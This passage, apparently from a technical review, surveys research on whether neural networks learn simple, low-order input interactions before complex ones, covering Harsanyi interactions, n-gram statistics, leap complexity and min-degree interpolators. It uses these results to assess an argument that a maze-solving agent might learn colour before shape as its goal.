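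Even as the average order rises, therefore, a network continues to use low-order interactions, the kind it learned early, on most images. If chance determines which images need high orders, many of the high-order interactions probably don't correspond to anything complex in the task.

The most recent measurements come from Zhang, Ren and Lou, who trained VGG-16, a 16-layer image network, for 256 epochs on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 categories. They tracked the interactions among ten blocks in one validation image from each category and found the same two phases. The group's earlier studies chose ten patches at random from the central part of each image, whereas this one used the ten most active blocks, so the pattern evidently appears with either choice.

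Their curves show shares of strength rather than amounts. At each checkpoint they divide the strength at each order by the average over all orders, because the network's outputs grow so much during training that raw strengths would be hard to compare. If the total strength of low orders grows from 8 to 12 while that of high orders grows from 2 to 8, the low orders' share falls from 80% to 60%. The curve for low orders may therefore fall during the second phase even if the network keeps learning low-order interactions throughout it.

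For the same reason, the curves don't show when the network starts to learn each interaction. A high-order interaction might begin to form in the first epoch, grow slowly, and pass the threshold for salience only in the fiftieth. The measurements support the claim that low orders dominate early and dominate less later, but they don't show that the network finishes learning one order before it starts the next.

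The ten inputs are also very coarse. If a single patch held the whole object in the maze agent's picture, redness and the shape of a cross could both be first-order effects, and the two-phase pattern would give no reason to expect the agent to learn colour before shape.

### Which orders generalize

Zhang, Ren and Lou tested how well interactions generalize by splitting the Tiny-ImageNet training images in half and training a VGG-16 on each half. They counted an interaction in the first network as generalizable if the second also had a salient interaction of the same sign among the same blocks. This test produced the figures given earlier, which fall from over 70% at the first order to 32.75% at the sixth. Across all orders, 42.7% of the positive effect and 31.6% of the negative effect generalized. After only 8 epochs, most of the interaction strength was at orders one and two and already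 generalized well.

Agreement between two networks would decline somewhat with order by chance alone. There are only ten single blocks, all chosen because they are active, so two networks will often agree on which ones matter. They would seldom agree by accident on sets of six blocks, because there are 210 such sets and few have a strong effect. A third of the sixth-order effect nevertheless appears in both networks, which is surprisingly high. Some high-order interactions must therefore reflect regularities in the images, so overfitting can't fully explain the second phase.

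An interaction that generalizes in this sense can also rely on a spurious feature, one that correlates with the label in training but doesn't determine it. If most cows in both halves of the data stand on grass, both networks may learn that green patches indicate a cow, and the test will count this as a generalizable interaction. Two maze agents trained on different halves of the mazes could likewise share an interaction based on redness. The result therefore doesn't show that the low-order interactions learned early are the ones the designers wanted.

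Other comparisons between networks also found that low-order interactions are more widely shared. Zhang, Ren and Lou compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen language model with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and found the most overlap at orders one and two. There were too few interactions at orders eight to ten to draw conclusions. In *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found that different networks trained on the same task had more low-order interactions in common, and that the effects of these interactions changed less when the researchers added small amounts of noise to the input. In most of the finished networks they studied, the early and middle layers contained many redundant interactions, which later layers removed. This resembles the first phase of training, but the early layers of a finished network are not a record of its early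 training.

### Strong at both ends

*The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, which shares two authors with the 2026 study, appears to contradict the two-phase pattern. It measures how strongly pairs of inputs interact at different context orders, meaning with different numbers of the other inputs visible. For each context order, it averages the absolute strength over all pairs, then divides by the average over all context orders. This relative strength is high when less than about a tenth or more than about nine tenths of the other inputs are visible, and lowest when about half are. The same U-shaped curve appears in convolutional image networks, vision transformers, language models, networks for three-dimensional objects and networks for tabular data. It appears by epoch 10 and changes little during the rest of training.

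The paper concludes that networks easily learn both low-order and high-order interactions, and supports this with a theorem about the strength of the learning signal. If "high-order" meant the same as in the two-phase studies, networks would have high-order interactions almost from the start, and there would be no separate phase for learning them.

But context order is how much of the input is visible when someone tests a pair of variables. In the paper's own words, low and high orders "do not correspond to different variable pairs".

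The two measures can give very different results for the same function. If a function of ten inputs gives an independent random number for every masked version of its input, its total Harsanyi strength peaks at order six, as described above. A pair's strength at a given context order, however, is an average over all contexts of that size. There is one context with no other inputs, one with all eight others, and 70 with four. The average of 70 independent random numbers is typically about an eighth as large as a single one, so the curve by context order is high at both ends and low in the middle. Trained networks aren't random functions, but the example shows that a U-shaped curve can appear without a learned preference for high orders.

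The U shape at epoch 10 shows that the networks already have some interactions among three or more inputs, because a network with only the effects of single inputs and pairs would have a flat curve. Interactions among three inputs are enough to produce the U shape, as the calculation for one pair in the previous section showed. A network near the end of the first phase, with strong pairwise interactions and some three-input interactions of the opposite sign, would fit both sets of results.

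The two measures are harder to reconcile later in training. Harsanyi interactions among many features have the most weight at high context orders, so as a network acquires them in the second phase, the right end of the U should change more than the left. Yet the whole curve barely moves. The findings of Zhang, Cheng and colleagues may explain this. If the late interactions appear on only some inputs and mostly cancel one another, they can add a lot to the total Harsanyi strength, which ignores signs, but hardly change a pair's strength at any context order, which is a signed sum. Computing both measures on the same checkpoints would test this.

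The bottleneck paper also trained networks to favour particular context orders, by adding a loss that depends on how the output changes as more of the input becomes visible. This is more informative about generalization than watching ordinary networks, since the researchers changed the order themselves. For VGG-16 on Tiny-ImageNet, the results were:

| Network | Training loss | Gap between test and training loss |
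|---|---|---|
| Favouring low orders | 0.226 | 1.75 |
| Normal | 0.006 | 2.98 |
| Favouring high orders | 0.011 | 3.35 |

Adding the two columns gives test losses of about 1.98, 2.99 and 3.36, with the low-order network lowest. The same ranking holds for the other three combinations of network and data that the paper reports. The low-order network also fits the training data worst, and a network that fits badly often has a small gap, but that doesn't fully explain a network that also does best on new images. Test loss can differ from accuracy, however, and a normal network may have a high test loss mainly because it is too confident when it is wrong.

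### Evidence from the statistics of images

All of the evidence described so far comes from one group, which counts more than 30 papers in its theory of interactions. Other researchers have reached a similar conclusion by a different method, examining which statistics of the data a network uses at each stage of training. The simplest statistics are the mean values of each pixel in each class of images. Covariances, which describe how pairs of pixels vary together, are the next simplest, followed by statistics of three or more pixels.

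These properties of the data are connected to interactions in the network. Suppose each class followed a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve extended to many variables. If the classes differed only in their means, the best classifier's log odds would be a sum of separate pixel effects, which are interactions of order 1. If the classes also differed in their covariances, the log odds would also include products of two pixels, which are interactions of order 2.

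Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, found that image networks first classify by means and covariances and use higher-order statistics only later. They trained convolutional networks and vision transformers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The pattern appeared even in networks already trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection. Those networks had complex features from the start, so a lack of such features can't fully explain their early reliance on simple statistics.

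*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) describes that work as training networks on a series of increasingly accurate imitations of the real data. Belrose and colleagues did the reverse, training networks on real images and testing them on imitations. Some of the imitations matched the means and covariances of a CIFAR-10 class but were otherwise as random as possible, and to a person they look nothing like aeroplanes or horses. Networks learned to classify them well early in training and then lost the ability.

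Another test used real photographs, edited so that the values of each pixel followed the distribution found in a different class. A Pekinese dog given the pixel statistics of goldfish, for example, is slightly redder but still obviously a dog. Between about 16 and 4,096 training steps, networks tended to assign the edited images to the class that supplied the statistics, and the effect was strongest at around 512 steps. In these images the simple and complex features conflict, as colour and shape do in the maze with the blue cross and the red ring, and a network early in training relies on the simple ones.

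The networks later changed their answers. But relying on simple statistics causes errors on ordinary photographs, which gives training something to correct, whereas following redness causes no errors in the training mazes.

### Language models

The simplest statistics of text are the frequencies of n-grams, which are single words or tokens (unigrams), neighbouring pairs (bigrams) and longer sequences. Belrose and colleagues prove that these frequencies correspond to the statistics used for images. If a variable is 1 when a certain token is in a certain position and 0 otherwise, the frequency of a bigram is the average product of two such variables, just as the covariance of two pixels depends on their average product.

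They tested checkpoints of Pythia, a family of language models, on artificial text that kept only the unigram or only the bigram frequencies of the training data. The loss on this text fell early in training as the models learned these frequencies, then rose as their predictions came to depend on structure that the artificial text didn't have. It later fell again because of in-context learning, in which a model uses the earlier part of a passage to predict the rest. If the passage so far is random, a model can adjust its predictions to match, so the second fall isn't a return to simple statistics.

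Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, confirmed the progression on a much larger scale. They examined 1,418 checkpoints, including Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, versions of GPT-2, and models with two non-transformer architectures, Mamba and RWKV. They compared the probabilities each model gave to tens of thousands of words, in sentences absent from the training data, with the probabilities from n-gram statistics. The match with unigrams peaked first, then bigrams, and so on up to five-word sequences.

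Word frequency (unigram probability) and five-word probability are correlated, so the researchers also estimated the influence of each while holding the other constant. Early in training, the influence of word frequency rose sharply, while that of five-word sequences stayed at zero or slightly below. The influence of word frequency then fell and that of five-word sequences rose, until both levelled off. Larger models moved further away from simple word frequencies. Even late in training, models gave common words a higher probability than the preceding four words justified.

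Biderman and colleagues cite related evidence from inside the models. Chang and Bergen (2025) found that language models form a small subnetwork for bigrams early in training. This kind of evidence is a more direct measure of when a model learns something than a correlation between outputs is, because researchers can look for the mechanism at each checkpoint.

N-grams mix up order with distance, since a five-word sequence both involves more words than a bigram and reaches further back. Michaelov and colleagues also measured something that helps separate the two, the similarity in meaning between a word and the average of all the words before it in the sentence. This is roughly a sum of comparisons between pairs of words, some of them far apart. The influence of this similarity rose in the first phase, together with that of word frequency and before that of five-word sequences. So the models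 learned some long-distance relationships early, provided that these involved few words at a time.

Frequency is harder to rule out. A five-word sequence can never be more common than the words in it, so a model sees fewer examples of it. If networks learn common patterns first, as Biderman and colleagues suggest they might, they will learn short n-grams before long ones whether or not order itself matters.

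Rende and colleagues went beyond n-grams by using the clones described in the previous section, in which the interacting tokens needn't be neighbours. The model that generates a clone predicts a hidden token from weighted sums of the visible ones. It squares such sums between layers, so its depth sets the clone's highest order. Squaring ax₁ + bx₂ gives a²x₁² + 2abx₁x₂ + b²x₂², and the middle term contains two visible tokens. With the hidden token, that makes an interaction of order 3. Squaring again doubles the number of visible tokens to four, which raises the order to 5.

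A model with n layers squares its values n − 1 times and reaches interactions of order 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1. Connections that skip the squaring keep the lower orders available. Models with two, four and six layers therefore produce clones with interactions up to orders 3, 9 and 33.

Rende and colleagues trained a BERT-style model with four attention blocks on the real text of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and tested it on the clones during training. For about 20 epochs the loss fell almost equally on all the clones, as it would if the model were learning only what they had in common. The loss levelled off on the low-order clones after about 60 epochs but kept falling on the high-order clone.

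The stages were easier to tell apart with TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The loss on the order-3 clone changed little after 10,000 training steps. On the order-9 clone it levelled off after about 30,000, and on the order-33 clone it was still falling at 100,000. The stages separated similarly in a small GPT-style model, which predicts the next token rather than a hidden one. Its loss on low-order clones levelled off within 500 steps.

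However, a flat curve doesn't prove that the model has stopped improving on low-order interactions. It might still be improving on them while coming to expect high-order structure that the clone lacks. The first change would lower the loss and the second would raise it, as happened with Pythia on the artificial bigram text, so the two could cancel out. The clones also have defects. Rende and colleagues made them by repeatedly replacing single tokens in real passages, and they acknowledge that some correlations may remain. The order-3 clone of one story includes "He was very hungry lion the with not could play the ball". It is somewhat reassuring that results hardly changed when they used 70 rounds of replacement instead of 20. The five training runs behind the BERT curves all began from the same parameters, so they don't show how much the timing depends on the starting point.

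The clearest case of learning in stages comes from Rende and colleagues, who trained their simplified transformers on sequences of 20 tokens that they generated from four-body interactions. A one-layer model got as far as the best possible two-body approximation of the data, and a two-layer model reached the best three-body approximation. A three-layer model learned the full distribution, but its loss first plateaued at the two-body level and then at the three-body level. Its layers changed in order from last to first.

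The architecture probably sharpened these stages, because a two-body fit needs only the last layer, while higher orders need several. A standard transformer might learn the same data more smoothly. But the experiment does address the problem of frequency, because the four-body interactions shaped every sequence in the data. The model had as many chances to learn them as simpler ones, and it still learned the two-body approximation first.

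## Why gradient descent tends to reach low orders first

Frequency can't fully explain why networks learn simple interactions first. Another explanation is that, in a network with small random weights, an input that matters by itself produces a stronger gradient than inputs that matter only in combination do.

### The gradient at the start of training

Suppose a two-layer network receives d inputs, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label y depends on only a few of them. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies the inputs by its weights w₁, …, w_d, adds the results to get a total s, and outputs σ(s), where σ is a smooth function. The second layer multiplies each neuron's output by another weight, a, and adds the results. At the start of training, the first-layer weights have random signs and a size of about 1/√d, and the second-layer weights are so small that the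 network's output is close to zero.

The error on every example is therefore almost exactly y. With squared loss, gradient descent changes w₁ in proportion to

a × average of [y × x₁ × σ′(s)],

where σ′ is the slope of σ.

If y = x₁, then y × x₁ is always 1, which leaves only the average slope of σ. That average does not depend on the number of inputs.

If y = x₁x₂x₃x₄, then y × x₁ is x₂x₃x₄, which is +1 as often as −1. The average would be zero if the slope σ′(s) were unrelated to this product, but they are slightly related because s includes w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄. If we expand σ′(s) in powers of s, the first power that contains x₂x₃x₄ is s³, which includes 6w₂w₃w₄x₂x₃x₄. The average is therefore a constant times w₂w₃w₄, or about (1/√d)³. With d = 100 inputs, each weight is about a tenth, so the gradient is about a thousandth of what it was for the single input.

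*SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) calculates that, for a product of k inputs, the gradient is about d^(−(k−1)/2) for weights on the relevant inputs and d^(−(k+1)/2) for the rest. Each extra input in the product shrinks the gradient by a factor of √d, because the gradient then includes one more small weight as a factor. The order in this calculation is the Fourier degree.

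### From a weak gradient to a long wait

Larger steps could make up for a small gradient if there were no noise. Online stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one new example per step. A single example pushes w₁ about equally hard whether y is x₁ or a product of four inputs, but for the product, nearly half the pushes go the wrong way.

Let η be the size of a typical push. After T steps, the random pushes have moved a weight by about η√T, which must stay below the weight's starting size of 1/√d, or noise will exceed it. The systematic part of the pushes has added up to about ηT × d^(−(k−1)/2), which must reach 1/√d before the weight grows noticeably. Both conditions can hold only if √T is at least d^((k−1)/2), so T must be at least about d^(k−1). For a product of four inputs out of 100 (k = 4, d = 100), that is at least about a million steps.

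The loss hardly changes during this wait. But the gradient for each relevant weight is a product of the other relevant weights, so once they start to grow, they speed up each other's growth and the loss drops suddenly.

For a single relevant input, the formula d^(k−1) gives one step, which is too few. Noise in all d weights adds up to about η√(dT), while the one useful weight grows as ηT and overtakes the noise only after about d steps. The estimate therefore becomes d^max(k−1, 1).

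### Staircases and leaps

The product of four inputs is hard to learn because no smaller group of its inputs reveals anything about the label. A staircase function adds terms that do:

y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄.

The first term gives w₁ a strong gradient, and w₁ grows until its size no longer depends on d. The term x₁x₂ gives w₂ a gradient proportional to w₁, so this gradient rises from about a tenth to about 1 as w₁ grows. Once w₂ has grown, w₃ gets a strong gradient, and then w₄ does. Each stage takes about d steps.

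In *The staircase property*, Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) trained the same five-layer network on two functions of 30 inputs, a staircase of degree 10 and the bare product of ten inputs. The network learned the staircase almost perfectly, picking up its terms in order of degree, but made no real progress on the product.

A function has the merged-staircase property if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new input, even if they don't form a single chain. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ has this property because the first four terms introduce all the inputs. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ doesn't, because x₃ and x₄ first appear in the same term. *The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) proves that the property is necessary, and nearly sufficient, for a very wide two-layer network to learn a function from a number of examples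 proportional to d.

The known exceptions have symmetrical terms. In x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂x₃, the three inputs are interchangeable, so neurons come to give them equal weights. *SGD learning on neural networks* predicts that the network will need many more steps to break this symmetry. The majority function has the same symmetry. But both functions depend only on the sum of their three inputs, so a network could in principle represent them with equal weights.

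Leap complexity extends the idea to functions that need bigger jumps. It is the largest number of new inputs that the network must pick up at once when it learns the terms in the best order. A function with the merged-staircase property has leap 1, and a bare product of k inputs has leap k. For leap k, online SGD needs about d^max(k−1, 1) steps. With 100 inputs, and leaving out constants and logarithms, this gives:

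| Function | Degree | Leap | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| x₁x₂ | 2 | 2 | 100 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 3 | 10,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | 4 | 1,000,000 |
| x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | 2 | 100 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | 1 | 100 |

The last three functions all have degree 4, but the bare product takes ten thousand times as long to learn as the other two. A single intermediate term, x₁x₂, removes the difference.

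The constants can be large, so the ratios between step counts are more informative than the counts themselves. In one experiment in *SGD learning on neural networks*, a two-layer network with 50 inputs found the relevant inputs of a leap-1 function within 5,000 steps of 100 examples each, whereas the formula gives 50 steps.

Another of its experiments separates leap from degree. The researchers trained a network with 100 inputs on the sum of four products, those of the first input alone, the first five inputs, the first nine and the first 14. The network learned the products one at a time, with a plateau before each drop in the loss. The products of five and nine inputs each took roughly a million steps, because each added four new inputs. The product of 14 inputs added five and took roughly a hundred million steps.

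Degree does determine how many examples kernel methods need. These methods fit a weighted sum of fixed features, and they need at least about d⁴ examples for any function of degree 4, with or without a staircase. The neural network needs fewer examples for staircases because it changes its features as it learns.

### What this changes in the first premise

If order means Fourier degree, premise 1 holds along a single staircase but not in general. Suppose the label is a staircase over the first ten inputs plus the separate product x₁₁x₁₂x₁₃. The time to learn the staircase, including its tenth-degree term, grows in proportion to the number of inputs, d, while the time to learn the third-degree product grows as d². When d is large enough, the network learns the tenth-degree term before the third-degree product.

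A function's leap can't exceed its degree, so a low-degree function is always fairly quick to learn by this measure, while a high-degree function may be quick or slow. A more accurate premise would be that networks first learn what they can reach in small leaps from what they have already learned.

The difference from Harsanyi interactions is even larger. The AND of four inputs is a single Harsanyi interaction of order 4 when hidden inputs count as off. With +1 for on and −1 for off, it equals

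(1 + x₁)(1 + x₂)(1 + x₃)(1 + x₄)/16.

Multiplying this out gives every possible product of the four inputs, including each input alone, so the function's leap is 1. Each coefficient is only 1/16, which slows learning but doesn't change how training time grows with d. The leap calculation therefore doesn't explain why high-order Harsanyi interactions would come late in general.

So comparing the orders of two candidate goals isn't enough. The agent has intermediate steps towards recognising a cross if parts of it, such as a corner or an arm, help to predict reward during training, but not if only the complete shape predicts reward.

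### Training as learning under noise

*Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* gives a separate explanation for two-phase training, in which low-order Harsanyi interactions dominate before higher-order ones appear. It takes the finished network's interactions as the target and calculates how much of each a network would have learned if its parameters were still noisy. It then models training as a gradual reduction in this noise.

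The theory covers all masked versions of one input. Noise makes each interaction's contribution vary at random, with a variance of 2ᵗσ² for an interaction of order t. Training minimises the average squared error, in which this noise acts as a penalty of 2ᵗσ² times the square of the interaction's strength. For a given strength, the penalty doubles with each variable added to the interaction.

The effect is easiest to see when the target contains a single interaction. All t of its inputs are visible, as an interaction requires, in a fraction 2⁻ᵗ of the masked versions, so the network minimises

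2⁻ᵗ × (w* − w)² + 2ᵗσ² × w²,

where w* is the final strength and w is the current one. The minimum is at w = w*/(1 + 4ᵗσ²). When σ² is 0.01, the network has 96% of a first-order interaction, 61% of a third-order one and 9% of a fifth-order one. When σ² falls to 0.0001, it has 91% of the fifth-order interaction too.

The theory gives the right sequence for the second phase, but most of the result comes from its assumptions. The variance of 2ᵗσ² follows if the output noise is independent for every masked version of the input, but noise in the parameters would tend to affect similar masked inputs similarly. The theory also assumes that the noise in different interactions is independent. But interactions are calculated from overlapping sets of outputs, so independent noise in the outputs would make the noise in the interactions correlated. The correlation is about −0.7 between the noise in the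 interaction of one input and the noise in the interaction of a pair that contains it. The paper presents independence as a simplification.

The theory also doesn't model training steps. To compare it with real networks, the researchers chose the σ² at each epoch that gave the closest match to the measured distribution of interaction strengths. The good match is some evidence for the theory, because a single number had to fit the whole distribution. But the theory doesn't predict when an interaction will appear, or which interactions the network will eventually learn. It explains the first phase only as movement from random initial interactions towards the best solution under heavy noise.

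### Averaging over contexts

*The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* presents a theorem about "contextual variability", the number of contexts in which a pair of inputs can be measured. With n inputs and m others visible, there are C(n−2, m) contexts, and this number is largest when m is in the middle of its range.

The theorem divides each parameter update into parts, one for each pair and each context order m. Each part is an average over contexts. If the gradients from different contexts have a mean of zero and are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and their average shrinks with the square root of the number of contexts. The theorem therefore gives a learning strength proportional to

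(n − m − 1)/√C(n−2, m).

The factor in front comes from the pair's weight in the network's output, which falls as m rises. With 12 inputs, the strength at m = 5 is about 0.03 times its value at m = 0, and at m = 10 it is about 0.09 times that value. The strength follows a lopsided U, much higher at low m than at high m.

The imbalance becomes extreme with more inputs. *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (2021), an earlier version of the work, divided images into a 16 × 16 grid of patches. For 256 inputs, the formula predicts that the strength at the high end is 0.4% of the strength at the low end, and that the strength in the middle is practically zero. Both versions fit the formula to real networks by using a smaller n, on the grounds that networks' features are redundant. That may be reasonable, but it makes the close match weaker evidence for the formula.

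The assumption of a zero mean is more of a problem. The later version reports testing it, but that mean is taken over all pairs of inputs as well as all contexts. Suppose the gradients for half the pairs point one way in every context, and the gradients for the other half point the opposite way. The overall mean is zero, but averaging over contexts cancels nothing for any individual pair, so the dip in the middle needn't appear. A network would use these consistent gradients to learn that two inputs belong together. In the leap calculation, the mean gradient is the signal and the variation around it is noise, whereas this theorem assumes the overall mean is zero and measures the variation.

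Even if its assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't support the claim that low orders are learned first, because it predicts strong learning at both low and high context orders and doesn't predict which are learned first.

### How far the leap result reaches

The leap calculation is the only one of the three that derives the order of learning from the gradient, but its general form is still a conjecture. The proof in *SGD learning on neural networks* covers Gaussian inputs instead of bits, and sums of nested products in which each term adds at least two new inputs. It also modifies training so that the first layer trains before the second, with an extra step to keep that layer's weights from growing too large. The paper's experiments showed the same plateaus and drops under ordinary training, in some cases with five-layer networks and inputs of +1 and −1.

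The result also assumes that the number of relevant inputs stays fixed while d grows. Finding those inputs is then the hard part, and combining them adds only a constant, though that constant can matter in practice. In an experiment with Gaussian inputs, a two-layer network quickly found the three inputs of a short staircase but had trouble fitting its terms, while a five-layer network fitted them better and faster.

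Real training usually reuses examples, whereas online SGD uses each one only once. The paper conjectures that reuse reduces the number of examples needed to about d^max(k/2, 1) for leap k. For a product of four inputs out of 100, that would be about ten thousand examples instead of a million. The paper also cites an algorithm that learns certain polynomials from roughly d examples, whatever their leap. When gradient descent is slow to learn one of these polynomials, the cause is how it uses the data, not a lack of information in them.

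### Plateaus and saddle points

Each plateau in the loss corresponds to a saddle point, a setting of the parameters where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction. The *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* (2025), which covers functions that depend on a few directions in the input, describes training as visiting a finite sequence of saddle points before reaching the best solution. The leap at each saddle point determines how long the network takes to escape it.

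*Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) studies a small case in which the target is the sum of two ReLU neurons with different weights. A ReLU neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that is positive and zero otherwise. The direction midway between the two neurons' weights has leap 1, and the direction that separates them has leap 2. The network therefore learns the midway direction in the first stage of training and the separating direction in the second. This order can be visible even though the general formula gives nearly the same training time for leaps of 1 and 2.

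*A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) gives a related result for data more like images, whose statistics don't change when the whole pattern shifts sideways. If two classes of inputs have the same covariances and differ only in fourth-order statistics, online SGD needs about d³ examples to find the difference. It needs only about d examples if the classes differ at second order. These are the same powers of d as for products of four inputs and of two, and they fit the observation that image networks use means and covariances before higher-order statistics.

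### Correlated inputs

Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so the assumption of independent inputs fails badly for images. In *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features*, Cornacchia and Massoulié (2026) replace this assumption with a model in which a few hidden bits determine the label. The network sees only d noisy copies of these bits, grouped by the bit they copy. They prove that a two-layer network can learn any function of the hidden bits from a number of examples that grows only as a power of log d, if every group carries a clear enough signal.

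The earlier gradient calculation suggests why. A neuron's sensitivity to a hidden bit is the sum of its weights on all the copies of that bit. If the number of copies is roughly proportional to d, the sum of that many random weights of size 1/√d has a size that doesn't depend on d. The gradient from a product of four hidden bits therefore no longer shrinks as d^(−3/2).

This greatly reduces the advantage of low degree in data with a lot of redundancy. Cornacchia and Massoulié cite estimates that 784-pixel pictures of handwritten digits vary in only about 15 independent ways, and CIFAR-10 photographs in about 50. With so few underlying variables, the difference in difficulty between learning a single variable and learning a product of four could be far smaller than the number of pixels suggests. The theorem limits how hard any function of the hidden bits can be to learn, but a network might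 still learn simple functions of them first. The theorem also assumes a simplified procedure that trains the first layer for one step and then trains the second, whereas the experiments train both layers together.

### Deeper networks and other optimizers

Depth makes high-degree terms easier to reach. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (Ren, Wang and Lee, 2026) studies "hierarchical staircases", in which each term combines a few earlier terms. For example, the first level might contain products of two inputs, the second products of four and the third products of eight. The degree doubles at each level, so ten levels are enough to reach a product of 1,024 inputs.

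They prove that a network whose depth grows with the logarithm of d can learn such functions in time polynomial in d. For some of these functions, no fixed-depth network with smooth neurons, moderate weights and a number of neurons polynomial in d can give even a rough approximation. High degree is thus even less of an obstacle in a deep network, provided the target contains the intermediate terms.

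Like the proof of the original staircase theorem, this proof uses layerwise coordinate descent, which trains one layer after another, a few parameters at a time. Neither this proof nor the ones for SGD cover Adam, the variant of gradient descent that researchers commonly use to train language models.

### When two features always agree

In the leap results, the inputs vary independently, so only one function fits all the data. The maze agent's training breaks this condition because colour and shape always agree. In a simplified version, let x₁ stand for redness and x₂x₃x₄ for the shape of a cross, and suppose that both always equal the label. At the start of training, the gradient for redness doesn't depend on d, while the gradients for the three parts of the shape are about 1/d. With 100 inputs, the gradient for redness therefore starts about a hundred times as large. Learning redness may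 then remove the errors that drive the weights for shape before those weights can grow much.

This supports the argument about goals only because no part of the shape predicts reward by itself. If x₂ alone predicted the label fairly well, its weight would get a strong gradient from the start, and the network might learn something about shape alongside colour.

It is harder to develop a theory of which solution training ends at. Singular learning theory, as Levine (2026) describes it in *Math for AI safety*, gives precise results for an idealised learner that averages over all parameter settings, weighted by how well they fit the data. Levine calls it a central open question whether the theory's geometric account also predicts which solutions gradient descent reaches.

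## Which function a network picks on inputs it never saw

More than one function can fit a network's training data. Abbe and colleagues study which one the network learns, using an extreme test they call "generalization on the unseen". They train a network on every input in one region of the input space and on none outside it. Once the network fits that region perfectly, its outputs outside it depend only on its inductive bias and on chance.

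An earlier version of the test held a single input fixed during training. Suppose the label is x₁x₂, but x₂ is +1 in every training example. Then x₁ fits the training data as well as x₁x₂ does, and so does any weighted average of the two. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues proposed in *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2022) that networks tend towards the function of lower Fourier degree, which here is x₁.

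### The min-degree interpolator

An interpolator is a function that fits all the training data. Interpolators can be ranked by their degree profiles, which list a function's total weight at each degree from highest to lowest. The smaller of two profiles is the one with less weight at the highest degree where they differ, however much weight it has at lower degrees. The min-degree interpolator is the one with the smallest profile. It is unique, because if two different interpolators tied for the smallest profile, their average would also fit the data and would have a smaller profile.

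The function a network picks is often not the one with the least total weight. In the frozen example, x₁ has a total weight of 1, while ½(x₁ + x₁x₂) has a total weight of ½. When x₂ is −1, x₁ always has the wrong sign, while ½(x₁ + x₁x₂) is 0. A network that learned the function with the least total weight would therefore make smaller errors, as *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* points out with a similar example.

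### The restricted voters

In the main example from Abbe and colleagues, the label is the majority of three votes, and the first two voters never both vote −1 in training. At least one of x₁ and x₂ is then +1, so (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) = 0, which means that x₁x₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1. Multiplying by x₃ gives

x₁x₂x₃ = x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − x₃.

Substituting this into the expansion of majority, ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃), gives the min-degree interpolator:

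½(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃).

It has degree 2 instead of 3 and agrees with majority on all six kinds of vote that occur in training. On the other two it gives:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Majority | Min-degree interpolator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

The function's output has the wrong sign in the first row and the wrong size in the second. Both errors arise because the function has no term that contains both x₁ and x₂, so it adds the effects of the first two votes separately. When the third vote is +1, every training label is +1, so changing the first two votes has no effect and the output stays at +1. When the third vote is −1, changing either of the first two votes from +1 to −1 lowers the training label by 2, so the function subtracts 2 twice from +1 and outputs −3.

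### Proofs for simple models

The most general proof concerns random features models. These are two-layer networks whose first layer keeps its random starting weights, so that training changes only how the neurons' outputs are combined. As in the gradient calculation, each input in a product contributes a factor of about 1/√d, so a product of k out of d inputs appears in a typical neuron's output with a squared coefficient of about d^(−k). To build a function out of such neurons, the trained weights need a sum of squares of roughly

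sum over k of (the function's weight at degree k) × dᵏ.

Gradient descent that starts from zero reaches the interpolator that makes this sum of squares smallest. For the restricted voters with 100 inputs, and leaving out constants, the sum is ¾ × 100 + ¼ × 1,000,000 = 250,075 for majority and 1½ × 100 + ½ × 10,000 = 5,150 for the min-degree interpolator. As d grows, the highest-degree terms make up more of the sum, so the comparison of profiles starts with them.

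The minimum-norm interpolator keeps a little of the high-degree term, an effect Abbe and colleagues call leakage. In the calculation above, it keeps a fraction 2/(d + 1) of majority's three-way term, which is about 2% with 100 inputs and 12.5% with 15.

The proof requires neurons that can strongly express every relevant degree, but ReLU neurons express products of three or five inputs unusually weakly. Abbe and colleagues trained a ReLU random features model on x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₄x₅x₆ with x₁ fixed at +1. The model replaced the first term with x₂x₃, as expected, but split the second term equally between x₄x₅x₆ and x₁x₄x₅x₆.

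Two other proofs cover linear networks with one frozen input. Such networks output a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so they can account for the frozen input only by adding to the constant, which has degree 0, or by giving that input a weight, which has degree 1. A diagonal linear network, in which each input passes through its own chain of weights, gives the frozen input almost no weight if its starting weights are small enough. The same is true of two-layer fully connected linear networks, provided that the second layer starts with larger weights than the first. This result is only conjectured for deeper fully connected networks, though an experiment with four layers supports the conjecture.

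### Tests on Transformers

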